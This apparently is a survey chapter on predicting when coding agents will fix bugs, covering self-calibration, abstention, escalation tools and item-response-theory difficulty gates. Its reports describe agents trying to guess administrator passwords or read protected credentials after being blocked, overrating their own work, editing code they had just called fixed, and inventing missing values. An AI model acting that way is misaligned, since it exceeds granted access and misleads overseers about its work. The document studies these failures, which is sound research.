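Results from later in 2026 show smaller errors for some models and, in one case, underconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. They estimated the true success rates from 32 attempts at each task. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts and overestimated its success rate by 13 points. The other two models, each with 9 billion parameters, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points.

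A high success rate leaves less room for overconfidence, so these gaps do not show that GLM-5.2 is better at distinguishing tasks it will solve from tasks it won't. Its Brier score on the first set was 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 that a constant forecast of 72.8% would get on single attempts. The evidence from individual tasks is mixed. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once.

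In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own finished work on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little correlation with their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. A correction fitted to one model could therefore make another model's estimates worse.

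Longer reasoning may not solve the problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores, while more information about the task reduced the error. The reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested also did no better than the others on SWE-bench Verified.

### Training a model to estimate its chances

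Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. A common approach is reinforcement learning with a penalty of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected penalty is lowest when c equals the true chance of success, so in principle the model should learn calibrated probabilities.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to estimate its chance of success in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At every step the agent stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed, and its reward depended on how well that number matched the final outcome. Four versions of the reward cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate of success, as the average stated confidence fell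 from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

Training also improved the ranking at the first step, before the game had responded to any action, raising AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent became better at distinguishing tasks, the ability required for a gate, but not at distinguishing attempts at the same task. Training mainly made the information available earlier, since the untrained agent already ranked tasks well after two more steps. Selecting half the tasks by average confidence over the first three steps gave a success rate of 36% without training and 35% to 36% with it.

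Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that the squared penalty can still produce a poor gate. In practice it pushes confidence towards 0 and 1, which removes distinctions among the most confident answers. Their method, CARE, pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts as many as possible within a permitted risk. It then rewards the model for placing correct answers above that threshold and wrong ones below it. Additional rewards encourage the model to use more varied confidence values.

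On mathematics questions, coverage at a 5% selective risk was 0.8% with the squared penalty and 42.4% with CARE. When the researchers tested the mathematics-trained models on other subjects, coverage rose from 4.9% to 15.9%, but the area under the risk-coverage curve barely changed, from 0.387 to 0.377, so the benefit there was concentrated among the most confident answers. The models give these estimates with a finished answer, which is closer to judging a patch than to choosing a bug.

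Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger model. One model, fine-tuned on examples with written explanations, could solve 81.8% of mathematics questions and chose to solve 82.4%. Only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of these decisions to 87.8%. It also preserved the models' mathematical ability, whereas fine-tuning on the decision alone left them with about a third of it on average.

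None of these training experiments involved repairing code, so they show only that such training can work on other tasks. The training may also give a model only limited knowledge of its own abilities. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared models trained to predict their own accuracy on visual tasks with models trained on another model's results. Training on its own results taught a model its overall success rate, but did not make it reliably better at identifying which kinds of task would be hard for it.

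## Agents that are allowed to decline the task themselves

An agent can also decline a bug after it has started work, by ending its run without a patch. The team still pays for the run up to that point, but the agent can base its decision on the code and the results of its own tests. A gate that acts before the run doesn't have this information.

There are three good reasons to leave the code unchanged, and each calls for a different response from the team.

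| Reason for making no change | Chance that an attempt succeeds | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is too hard | Low, and likely to stay low for this agent | Give the bug to an engineer or a stronger agent |
| The bug is already fixed | Close to 1 if the hidden tests decide, because they already pass | Close the report |
| Something needed is missing | Close to 0 until someone supplies it | Supply it and run the agent again |

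A single success probability doesn't distinguish these cases. In the earlier cost example, the team should decline a bug with π = 0.05. Another bug might have π = 0 only because the agent can't write to the source files. If write access would raise π to 0.6, an attempt would have an expected gain of 37 at the same costs, so the team should grant access if that costs less than 37. A gate based on π would decline both bugs. It would accept the bug that was already fixed, although another fix is worth nothing.

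### When the bug is too hard

Most agents submit a patch even when they can't fix the bug. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that submitted a patch | 97% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Runs that solved the task | 65% | 44% | 18% | 50% |
| Submitted patches that failed | 33% | 56% | 82% | 29% |

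Gemini's patches failed least often, but at least some of its runs ended without a patch because they got stuck, so the low failure rate may not reflect a good reject option. On one task, all five Gemini runs repeated the same search commands until they reached the 250-step limit, although Claude and GPT-5 fixed that bug every time. A simple check for repeated commands flagged all five tasks on which Gemini never submitted a patch. Gemini was also the most expensive model, at $3.56 per task compared with $0.62 for GPT-5, so submitting fewer patches reduced the reviewing work but didn't save compute.

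Rerunning the agent doesn't reliably show that a bug is too hard for it. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. The five patches for a task were usually similar, so a team that treated agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would have trusted them.

### When the bug is already fixed

Bug trackers contain many stale reports, because someone may fix a problem without closing every report of it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests how agents handle these reports. It takes 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applies the developers' fix, and then gives the agent the original bug report. The correct response is to leave the executable code unchanged, though the agent may add tests or comments.

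Gloaguen and colleagues found that the five models they tested made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. They call this tendency to act when no action is needed "action bias". Mehta also found it in a smaller test of four models on ten tasks. Each model edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

Some of these edits may be harmless, since FixedBench counts any change to executable code as an error, but a reviewer would still have to read them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a needless edit, it changed code unrelated to the reported issue in 87% of cases and made a change with no effect on behaviour in 47%.

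The prompt's wording made a large difference. The next table compares three prompts for Sonnet 4.6. A language model classified the agent's behaviour for the first two rows, and its labels matched human labels only moderately well.

| Sonnet 4.6 on already fixed bugs | Bug report only | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
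| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 42.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Left the code unchanged | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |

The second prompt led the agent to discover the existing fix more often, but it made just as many needless edits. In at least 14% of those runs, it stated that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. Only the third prompt, which listed making no change as a valid outcome, reduced needless edits.

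GPT-5.4 mini responded even more strongly. It left the code unchanged in 60.5% of cases with the bug report alone and 88.5% with the third prompt. The second prompt lowered the rate to 47.5%, and an instruction to edit the codebase lowered it to 36.5%. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the rate by only about four percentage points.

The fix was easy to find in these tests because it was the latest change in the version history. When the researchers removed the history and left the agent to set up its own test environment, Sonnet's rate fell from 65.0% to 50.0% with the bug report alone, but was still 72.9% with the third prompt. In a real backlog, the fix could be hundreds of changes back, so the results from the easier setting are probably too optimistic.

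### When something is missing

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can't finish a repair without outside help. They took 102 solvable tasks and introduced faults such as read-only source files, a missing software package or a lost connection to the test environment. Eight models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

The researchers judged each run by when the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck, and they defined that evidence in advance for every lasting fault. If the source files are locked, the agent must have seen a refused edit and either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. If a package is missing, it must have seen the import fail and tried to install the package. If the connection drops, it must have seen three failures in a row, because a temporary version of the same fault clears after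 two.

Over-persistence means continuing past the point where only outside help can restore progress. Premature handoff means stopping before that point, or giving up on a temporary fault without retrying. The researchers call the gap between what the agent has observed and what it does next the evidence-action gap.

With the basic tools, agents facing a lasting barrier reached sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They could then have ended the run and reported that they couldn't verify a fix, but they made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third used up the whole budget. Some tried to guess administrator passwords or read protected credentials, always after reaching sufficient evidence.

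Chen and colleagues then added a tool that ends the run and requests human help, along with instructions on when to use it.

| Runs facing a lasting barrier | Basic tools | With the escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs stopped by a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that step | 3.9% | 0.7% |

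The effect depended on the model. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had usually run out of steps, readily used the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting barrier.

A separate experiment with that Qwen model shows why a missing item differs from a hard bug. When the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and let it continue. The researchers compared the ordinary set-up with one that reminded the agent of the errors it had already seen. They ran each set-up 510 times across five kinds of barrier, and the agent solved no tasks in either before the script intervened. Without the reminders, the agent asked for help in 83 runs and then solved the task in 39 of them. With the reminders, it asked in 217 runs and solved 111. About half the requests led to a fix, which is close to the agent's success rate on tasks with no barrier.

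Giving agents an escalation tool for reporting obstacles did not help with stale bug reports. Chen and colleagues tested agents on cases where the bug was already absent and the correct response was to submit no patch and explain why. Agents did this in 10.7% of runs with the basic tools and 11.5% with the escalation tool. GPT-5.6 Sol ended its run appropriately in 77.3% of cases with a lasting barrier but in none where the bug was absent, so the ability to recognise one reason to stop evidently doesn't carry over to another.

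Agents may also lack information rather than access. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed every value an agent needed for a set of edits. Claude Opus reported being blocked in all eight of its runs, and GPT-5 in none of its eight. Across six models, agents reported the problem in 17 of 46 runs. In the other runs, they mostly guessed or invented the values.

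A team also has to check whether a reported obstacle is real. When an agent first reports that it is blocked, the system in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) suggests a next step. The system escalates if the agent keeps repeating the report, or immediately if the agent declares the task infeasible, because that claim may be wrong.

### Better decisions or just fewer edits

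An agent can avoid all needless edits by never editing anything, so a single error rate can't show whether its decisions have improved. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the task it should attempt and declines the other.

Most of their tasks involve things like email and travel, but some results are relevant to software. Agents that completed the first task of a pair were no more likely than other agents to correctly decline the second, so a high solve rate isn't evidence that an agent can judge when to stop. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but never explained the problem. In code repair, a team that receives an empty patch without an explanation can't tell which of the three reasons applies.

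Gloaguen and colleagues measured the opposite error to needless editing, in which an agent leaves code unchanged when it still needs a fix. They applied a weaker model's failed patches to the code in 150 tasks, which left the bugs in place, and gave agents the partly fixed code.

| | Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | Sonnet 4.6, no change allowed | GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | GPT-5.4 mini, no change allowed |
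|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed code: edited needlessly | 35.0% | 19.5% | 39.5% | 11.5% |
| Partly fixed code: left unchanged | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Partly fixed code: bug fixed | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Original buggy code: bug fixed | 72.0% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 65.5% |

The paper's prose gives the share of partly fixed tasks that agents edited, while its table gives the share they left unchanged. The two agree except for GPT-5.4 mini given only the bug report, where the prose gives 23.7% as edited and the table gives 77.3% as unchanged. The table is probably right, because 77.3% is 116 of 150 tasks, whereas 23.7% of 150 isn't a whole number.

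On partly fixed code, the prompt made agents edit less but did not noticeably improve their targeting. Sonnet's edit rate fell from 35.0% to 19.5% on correct code and from 29.3% to 18.7% on broken code. An agent that decides well would edit broken code much more often than correct code, but neither Sonnet nor GPT-5.4 mini did so with either prompt. The correct and broken sets contain different tasks, so small differences between their edit rates mean little.

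Risk and coverage also suggest that the prompt had about the same effect on Sonnet as declining tasks at random. Coverage here is the share of partly fixed tasks that the model edited. With the prompt, Sonnet edited 28 of these tasks instead of 44, and its correct fixes fell from 13 to 9, so its selective risk only went from 70% to 68%. GPT-5.4 mini's risk fell further, from 76% to 56%, but the second figure comes from only nine edits.

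On the original buggy code, the prompt did no measurable harm. A stricter threshold for editing could explain this without a better risk-coverage curve, because an agent can usually reproduce an untouched bug and so may still attempt it. The comparison of prompts also suggests a change of threshold. Sonnet was about equally likely to say the bug was already fixed with the second and third prompts, but was much more willing to stop with the third. Permission to make no change therefore seems to move an agent mainly along its existing curve, which does little harm when the bug is fully fixed or untouched but hurts results when it is partly fixed.

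Suppose a backlog contains 20 bugs that are already fixed and five that are partly fixed. At Sonnet's rates, the prompt would prevent about three needless edits and lose about 0.1 fixes. The greater danger is that the team closes every report on which the agent makes no change. It would then close about four of the five partly fixed bugs with the prompt, and three or four without it.

The escalation tool also changed when agents stopped rather than what they had observed, since they had sufficient evidence at the same average step with or without it. The tradeoff was much better here, as success on tasks with no fault was almost unchanged, at 60.8% without the tool and 61.3% with it. When the connection failed temporarily, agents handed off prematurely in 10 of 816 runs, all of which produced empty patches. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra, all among the 15 runs where its file editor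 was the first tool to fail. It never handed off prematurely in the 87 runs where a terminal command failed first.

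## Predicting difficulty from the bug report and the repository

An agent that investigates a bug before declining it has already used part of its budget. A gate can avoid this by deciding before the agent starts, based on records of which agents solved which earlier bugs. Benchmarks have many such records. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used 83,000 public results from 166 agent submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A new bug has no record, so the gate has to predict its difficulty from features, or measurable properties of the report and the code.

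### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers. For code repair, the agents are the test-takers and the bugs are the questions. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

π = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

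Here θ is the agent's ability, β is the bug's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. An agent whose ability equals the bug's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 95% when it is three units above.

A fitting program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded outcomes. This is fairer than comparing raw solve rates, because a bug that half of the weak agents solved is easier than one that half of the strong agents solved. The model depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − β, so researchers must set the scale's zero point, for example by making the average ability zero.

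For a single agent, θ is constant, so the model ranks bugs by difficulty alone. The agent's ability affects the probabilities, and therefore how many bugs pass a given threshold, but not the risk-coverage curve.

The Rasch model assumes that the same bugs are hardest for every agent. This seems roughly true. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 issues. Differences in issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences in which issues suited which model accounted for only 4.6%. Choosing the model separately for each bug should therefore help little. When they trained a program to make that choice from the issue text, it solved 0.41 percentage points more issues than the best single model, with a 95% interval from −1.83 to 2.85.

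A two-parameter version of IRT relaxes the assumption by giving each bug a slope a, so that π = σ(a(θ − β)). Suppose one bug has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1, and another has a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 0.5. An agent with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of fixing the first and an 18% chance of fixing the second. For an agent with an ability of 2, the chances are 73% and 99%, so the order reverses. Bulut found that this version fits the SWE-bench Verified results better, but kept the Rasch model because the method for separating a language model's contribution from its scaffold's requires it. The two versions rank agents almost identically, but this doesn't show whether they also rank bugs identically, and a gate depends on the ranking of bugs.

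### From a predicted difficulty to a decision

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend IRT to new bugs in two stages. They first fit abilities and difficulties to recorded outcomes. They then fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from a bug's features f, choosing the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ (β_j − w · f_j − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum covers all bugs j in the training data. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the formula less likely to fit accidents in the data. This method is called ridge regression. For a new bug, the formula gives a predicted difficulty, and the Rasch model turns that into a probability for any agent of known ability.

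Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its language model and one for its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 has 2.61 and mini-SWE-agent has −0.46, so together they have an ability of 2.14. Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same scaffold has −2.12. In the earlier cost example, an attempt was worthwhile if π was above 35/120, or 0.29. Under the Rasch model, this is the same as

β < θ + ln(85/35) = θ + 0.89.

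The gate should therefore accept bugs with a difficulty below 3.03 for the Opus agent and below −1.23 for the Haiku agent.

| Predicted difficulty | Opus agent | Haiku agent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.87 (the average on SWE-bench Verified) | 0.95, accept | 0.22, decline |
| 0.41 (the average on SWE-bench Pro) | 0.85, accept | 0.07, decline |
| 3.30 (a hard bug) | 0.24, decline | 0.004, decline |

These decisions treat the predicted difficulty as exact, but real predictions have large errors. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) gives figures for two tasks which imply that difficulties on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of about 2.5. Even a useful predictor could therefore realistically have errors with a standard deviation of 2.

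Averaging over an error of that size changes the Opus agent's three probabilities to 0.87, 0.74 and 0.33. The third is now above the threshold, so the gate should accept the hard bug after all. Ge and colleagues judged their predictions by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the bugs. That order hasn't changed, so AUROC can't reveal the problem. A team with a cost threshold would have to recalibrate the probabilities on its own outcomes.

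### How well features predict the difficulty of new bugs

Ge and colleagues used two kinds of features, ratings and embeddings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task on fixed scales, such as how much specialised knowledge it required and how precisely the report described the error. A GPT-5.4 agent then explored the repository and rated its size, the complexity of its languages and how spread out the fix was likely to be. The embeddings were long lists of numbers that another language model computed from the text of each task and its solution.

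They divided each benchmark's tasks into five parts and predicted the outcomes on each part with a formula fitted to the other four. With both kinds of features, AUROC was 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.763 on SWE-bench Pro. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718 and 0.656.

These results overstate what a gate could achieve, because the features draw on the reference patch and the hidden tests, which do not exist for an open bug. Even the ratings of the problem statement came from a prompt that contained the solution. The researchers therefore repeated the ratings with some of the information removed.

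| Information behind the ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Available for an open bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | Yes |
| Also the repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | Yes |
| Also the tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | No |
| Also the reference patch | 0.845 | 0.750 | No |

The relevant figures for a gate that reads only the report are 0.786 and 0.718. Exploring the repository adds 0.01 to 0.02 but takes an agent 8 to 15 tool calls, which reduces the gate's savings. The missing information matters more on SWE-bench Verified, where the first two rows account for 62% of the total improvement over the baseline, compared with 84% on SWE-bench Pro.

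### How much of the AUROC comes from the agents

The baseline gives every bug the same score for a given agent. It can't help a team choose between bugs, yet its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified is 0.718. Krsteski and Meyer explain why. When the data cover many agents, AUROC compares a successful attempt by agent a on task t with a failed attempt by agent a′ on task t′. The order is correct if

θ_a − β_t > θ_a′ − β_t′,

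where the β values are the predicted difficulties. If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the condition reduces to θ_a > θ_a′. This is often true, because strong agents produce more of the successes and weak agents more of the failures.

They demonstrated the effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which include coding, mathematics and web navigation, with results from 497 agents.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC |
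|---|---|
| The fitted difficulties, randomly shuffled | 0.610 |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 |
| The average for the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| The fitted difficulty | 0.937 |

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.806 could therefore be useless for ranking the bugs in one backlog.

A rough calculation can remove the contribution of ability from the results of Ge and colleagues. Suppose that ability, predicted difficulty and everything else that affects an outcome are independent and normally distributed, and that half of all attempts succeed. If ρ is the correlation between a score and the sum of these influences, then

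AUROC = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ / √2) / 90,

with the angle in degrees. On SWE-bench Verified, the baseline's 0.718 corresponds to ρ² = 0.23, and the 0.797 for the report and repository corresponds to ρ² = 0.40. Predicted difficulty therefore explains about 0.18 of the total variance. For a single agent ability doesn't vary, so the share rises to 0.18 / (1 − 0.23), or 0.23. Converting this back gives an AUROC of about 0.72.

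The same method gives 0.70 for the problem statement alone and 0.79 with the tests and patch included. On SWE-bench Pro, it gives 0.66 for the problem statement alone, 0.68 with the repository added, and 0.70 with the tests and patch as well. These estimates are for an agent of average ability and depend on the assumptions.

An AUROC of 0.68 would still be somewhat better than that of the agents' own estimates before a run, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks. In the earlier example of choosing 50 of 200 bugs to attempt, the agent would fix about 24 bugs if the predictor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 21 if it had 0.62.

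Agents' past attempts at the same bugs can give much better rankings for other agents. Bulut ranked the tasks within each SWE-bench Verified submission by how other submissions had done on them and got an AUROC of 0.92. Shi and Assunção scored each issue by the failure rate of 16 other models and also got 0.92 across seven models. The gap between 0.72 and 0.92 measures how much difficulty the report and repository ratings fail to capture, and a more elaborate IRT model would not supply the missing information.

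Krsteski and Meyer recommend measuring the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulties within each benchmark, which excludes agents' ability. Their predictor used only descriptions of the task and its environment, without a reference solution. Its rank correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of training. Ge and colleagues also found weaker predictions on benchmarks left out of training.

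The length of the description was almost uninformative, with a correlation of 0.086. Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason briefly about the task, then measuring a smaller model's uncertainty about each token of that reasoning, raised the correlation to 0.193. The best result required five such models and several other features.

Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing their features takes 1/25 as many tokens as measuring difficulty by running agents. That estimate assumes ten runs per task, which suits a benchmark designer, but a gate that decides whether to attempt a bug is meant to save only one run. By their figures, the features take about 40,000 tokens per task and one run takes 100,000, so scoring a bug would take 40% as many tokens as attempting it.

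The predictor may be more useful for finding faulty training data. A bug's fitted difficulty reflects anything that makes agents fail, such as a test that rejects correct patches. One Django task that OpenAI had flagged for missing information had a success rate of only 9%. Its fitted difficulty was 1.46 standard deviations above the benchmark's average, but its predicted difficulty was only 0.05 above. A team could inspect bugs with large gaps like this before using their outcomes to fit a gate.

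### Features of the fix and features of the bug

A researcher with records from only one agent can predict outcomes directly, without IRT. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) does this for 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. An agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted each task up to eight times, with an average of 4.8 recorded runs. It solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and never solved 32.5%.

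They calculated 54 static features, none of which requires running an agent. Their best models combined many decision trees and predicted whether the agent solved a task at least once with an AUROC of 0.863. Retraining one of these models on separate groups of features gave the following results.

| Features | Number | AUROC | Available before a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 27 | 0.599 | Yes |
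| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | Yes |
| Repository and issue text | 41 | 0.839 | Yes |
| Reference patch | 13 | 0.846 | No |
| All | 54 | 0.863 | No |

The three most important features all come from the reference patch: the number of deleted lines, the number of separate blocks of edits and the average distance between those blocks. Higher values of each predict failure, and together they account for 29% of total feature importance. The fourth most important feature is the number of top-level directories in the repository, which a gate could use.

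A gate would probably work almost as well without the patch, since the features available before a fix still give 0.839 in the table. But this figure is hard to interpret because the researchers split the tasks at random, with 80% for training and the rest for testing. Repositories had an average of 29 tasks each, so most test tasks probably came from repositories that also appeared in training.

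Features such as the number of files and the total size in bytes can identify a repository almost uniquely. A model made of decision trees could therefore learn each repository's success rate and reuse it on the test set. Logistic regression, which can't isolate individual repositories so easily, had an AUROC of only 0.750 with all 54 features. The tree model's higher score could come from memorising repositories or from a non-linear relationship between size and difficulty.

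The repository mattered much less in studies of SWE-bench. Bulut found that the repository explained only 7% of the variation in task difficulty on SWE-bench Verified. Lee and colleagues found that difficulty had a correlation of just 0.03 with features of the repository and its history and 0.05 with features of the issue text, compared with 0.41 with the size and structure of the reference patch. But SWE-bench has only 12 repositories, so there is less variation for such features to explain.

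Even if repository features predict success across 1,553 projects, they would be little use to a team with a single codebase. The number of files and directories would be nearly the same for every bug in the team's backlog, so these features would give every bug nearly the same score. The team would have to rely on features that differ between bugs, and for an open bug those come mainly from the text of the report.

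The AUROC of 0.599 for issue text probably understates how much a bug report can reveal about difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson measured the text's length and grammar, using features such as the number of pronouns per sentence, but not what it says about the fault. The ratings in *Agent Psychometrics* came from a language model that could judge the content, and they appear to rank bugs better, although the two studies used different tasks and agents.

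The tree-based model was also well calibrated on the test set. Its Brier score was 0.129, compared with 0.219 for always forecasting the base rate. None of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave estimates that beat the equivalent constant forecast. However, the tree-based model predicts the probability of at least one success in several runs. The agent solved 67.5% of tasks at least once, but its average success rate per task was 59.3%, so a team allowing one attempt would have to recalibrate the model to predict single-attempt success.

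### Issues that developers gave to an agent

All of these studies use hidden tests to decide the outcome. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) uses a more practical measure of success, whether developers merged the agent's work. It covers 3,180 changes that GitHub Copilot proposed in response to real issues, including feature requests as well as bug reports. GPT-5-mini scored each issue on 32 criteria, using only the text that existed before Copilot started.

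A model that combined these scores with the length of the text and the project's history predicted merging with a median AUROC of 0.72. The length and history features alone gave 0.688, so the issue-quality scores added only about 0.03. Issues from the same project could again appear in both the training and test sets.

Sayagh compared merge rates for issues with high and low scores on each criterion.

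| Criterion | Difference in merge rate for high-scoring issues |
|---|---|
| Contains all the information needed | +16.7 points |
| Small enough for one automated change | +16.4 points |
| Identifies the relevant files or components | +6.4 points |
| Describes external dependencies | −6.9 points |
| Specifies the configuration or environment | −9.4 points |
| Gives steps to reproduce the problem | −11.5 points |

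The last result is surprising because reproduction steps should make a bug easier to fix. One possible reason is that issues with these steps describe real faults, while many others ask for routine changes that Copilot handles well. A gate that favoured detailed reports could therefore decline the wrong issues. The comparison doesn't show that rewriting an issue would change its outcome.

Developers merged 69.1% of the changes the model predicted they would merge (its precision), and the model identified 77.4% of all merged changes (its recall). The published figures imply an overall merge rate of roughly 58%. If the model had been used to decide which issues to attempt, it would have accepted about 65% of them and lowered the selective risk from 42% to 31%. Some of the remaining failures may have been good patches, since developers also close changes they no longer want.

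## A tested system: bug abstention and patch validation at Google

Google has tested using only the bug report to decide whether a repair agent should attempt a fix. In January 2025, Rondon and colleagues introduced Google's repair agent, Passerine, and proposed "repair abstention", by analogy with abstention in classification. They expected a deployed agent to receive bugs it couldn't fix and waste computing time on them.

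They also saw why it would be difficult. They had limited their own test set to bugs that suited an agent, such as those whose fix changed fewer than 150 lines. An open bug has no fix yet, so a gate has to predict such properties from the bug report.

Google's bug reports often give little help in locating the faulty code. In a sample of 2,000 bugs, only 18% of the descriptions contained at least two terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. When Passerine failed on a bug reported by a person, it had edited the correct file in only 3.5% of runs, compared with 53.8% for bugs reported by automated tools, whose reports are much more detailed.

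### From the bug report to the reviewer

Cambronero and colleagues published a working system in October 2025 and presented it at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. It puts a gate before the agent and patch validation after it. A bug passes through seven steps:

1. A small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the title and description and predicts "success" or "failure". The bug's score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "success".
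2. If the score is below 0.5, the system abstains.
3. Otherwise, a repair agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts the bug. In the main experiment it made 20 independent attempts, each with at most 25 steps.
4. The system builds the patched code and runs the tests that depend directly on the edited files. It rejects patches that fail, as well as patches from runs in which the agent's last test command failed.
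5. For each remaining patch, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a fix specification, which describes what a correct fix should do. The model sees the bug report and the original contents of the files that the agent edited, but not the patch.
6. A second call to the same model judges the patch, using the report, the specification and the results of any tests the agent ran. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.
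7. The system shows the patch to a reviewer or withholds it, depending on the verdict or the score.

The gate assumes that someone has already established that the bug needs a code change, so it does not deal with stale reports.

FlowAgent, a later Google agent that repairs tests that fail before a developer submits a change, also filters before and after each repair attempt. According to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), it first checks each change against a set of filters, then runs safety filters on the fix before showing it.

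### Two prompts and five guidelines

Cambronero and colleagues compared two prompts for the gate. The shorter one lists the agent's commands, gives its limit of 25 steps, and asks for a one-word prediction from the bug's title and description. The longer one adds five guidelines for recognising a bug that the agent is likely to fix:

- The report clearly describes the wrong behaviour and the change required.
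- It names the file, function or line at fault, or makes the location easy to find.
- The fix is likely to be small, simple and confined to one place.
- The problem is easy to reproduce from the information given.
- The report contains everything needed, with little to look up elsewhere.

The guidelines came from human judgement and were not fitted to the agent's results. Four authors read 50 other bug reports, rated how difficult the bugs seemed and noted what would help identify the fixable ones. One author then grouped the notes into the five categories. At least one guideline is open to question. In Sayagh's study of issues given to GitHub Copilot, those with steps to reproduce the problem had a lower merge rate, although that study also included feature requests.

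The gate seems to favour detailed reports. Those it accepted averaged 1,239 characters and 5.3 code-like names, compared with 772 characters and 3.0 names for those it declined. Accepted reports were also more likely to mention the root directory of Google's repository (31% against 12%), which usually means they contain a file path.

### What the gate did to 174 bugs

The main evaluation used 174 bugs reported by people. Each had a known fix and a hidden test used to determine whether a patch succeeded. Without the gate, a single attempt succeeded 11.29% of the time. On the bugs that the gate accepted, the success rate was 16.81% with the shorter prompt and 21.05% with the longer one.

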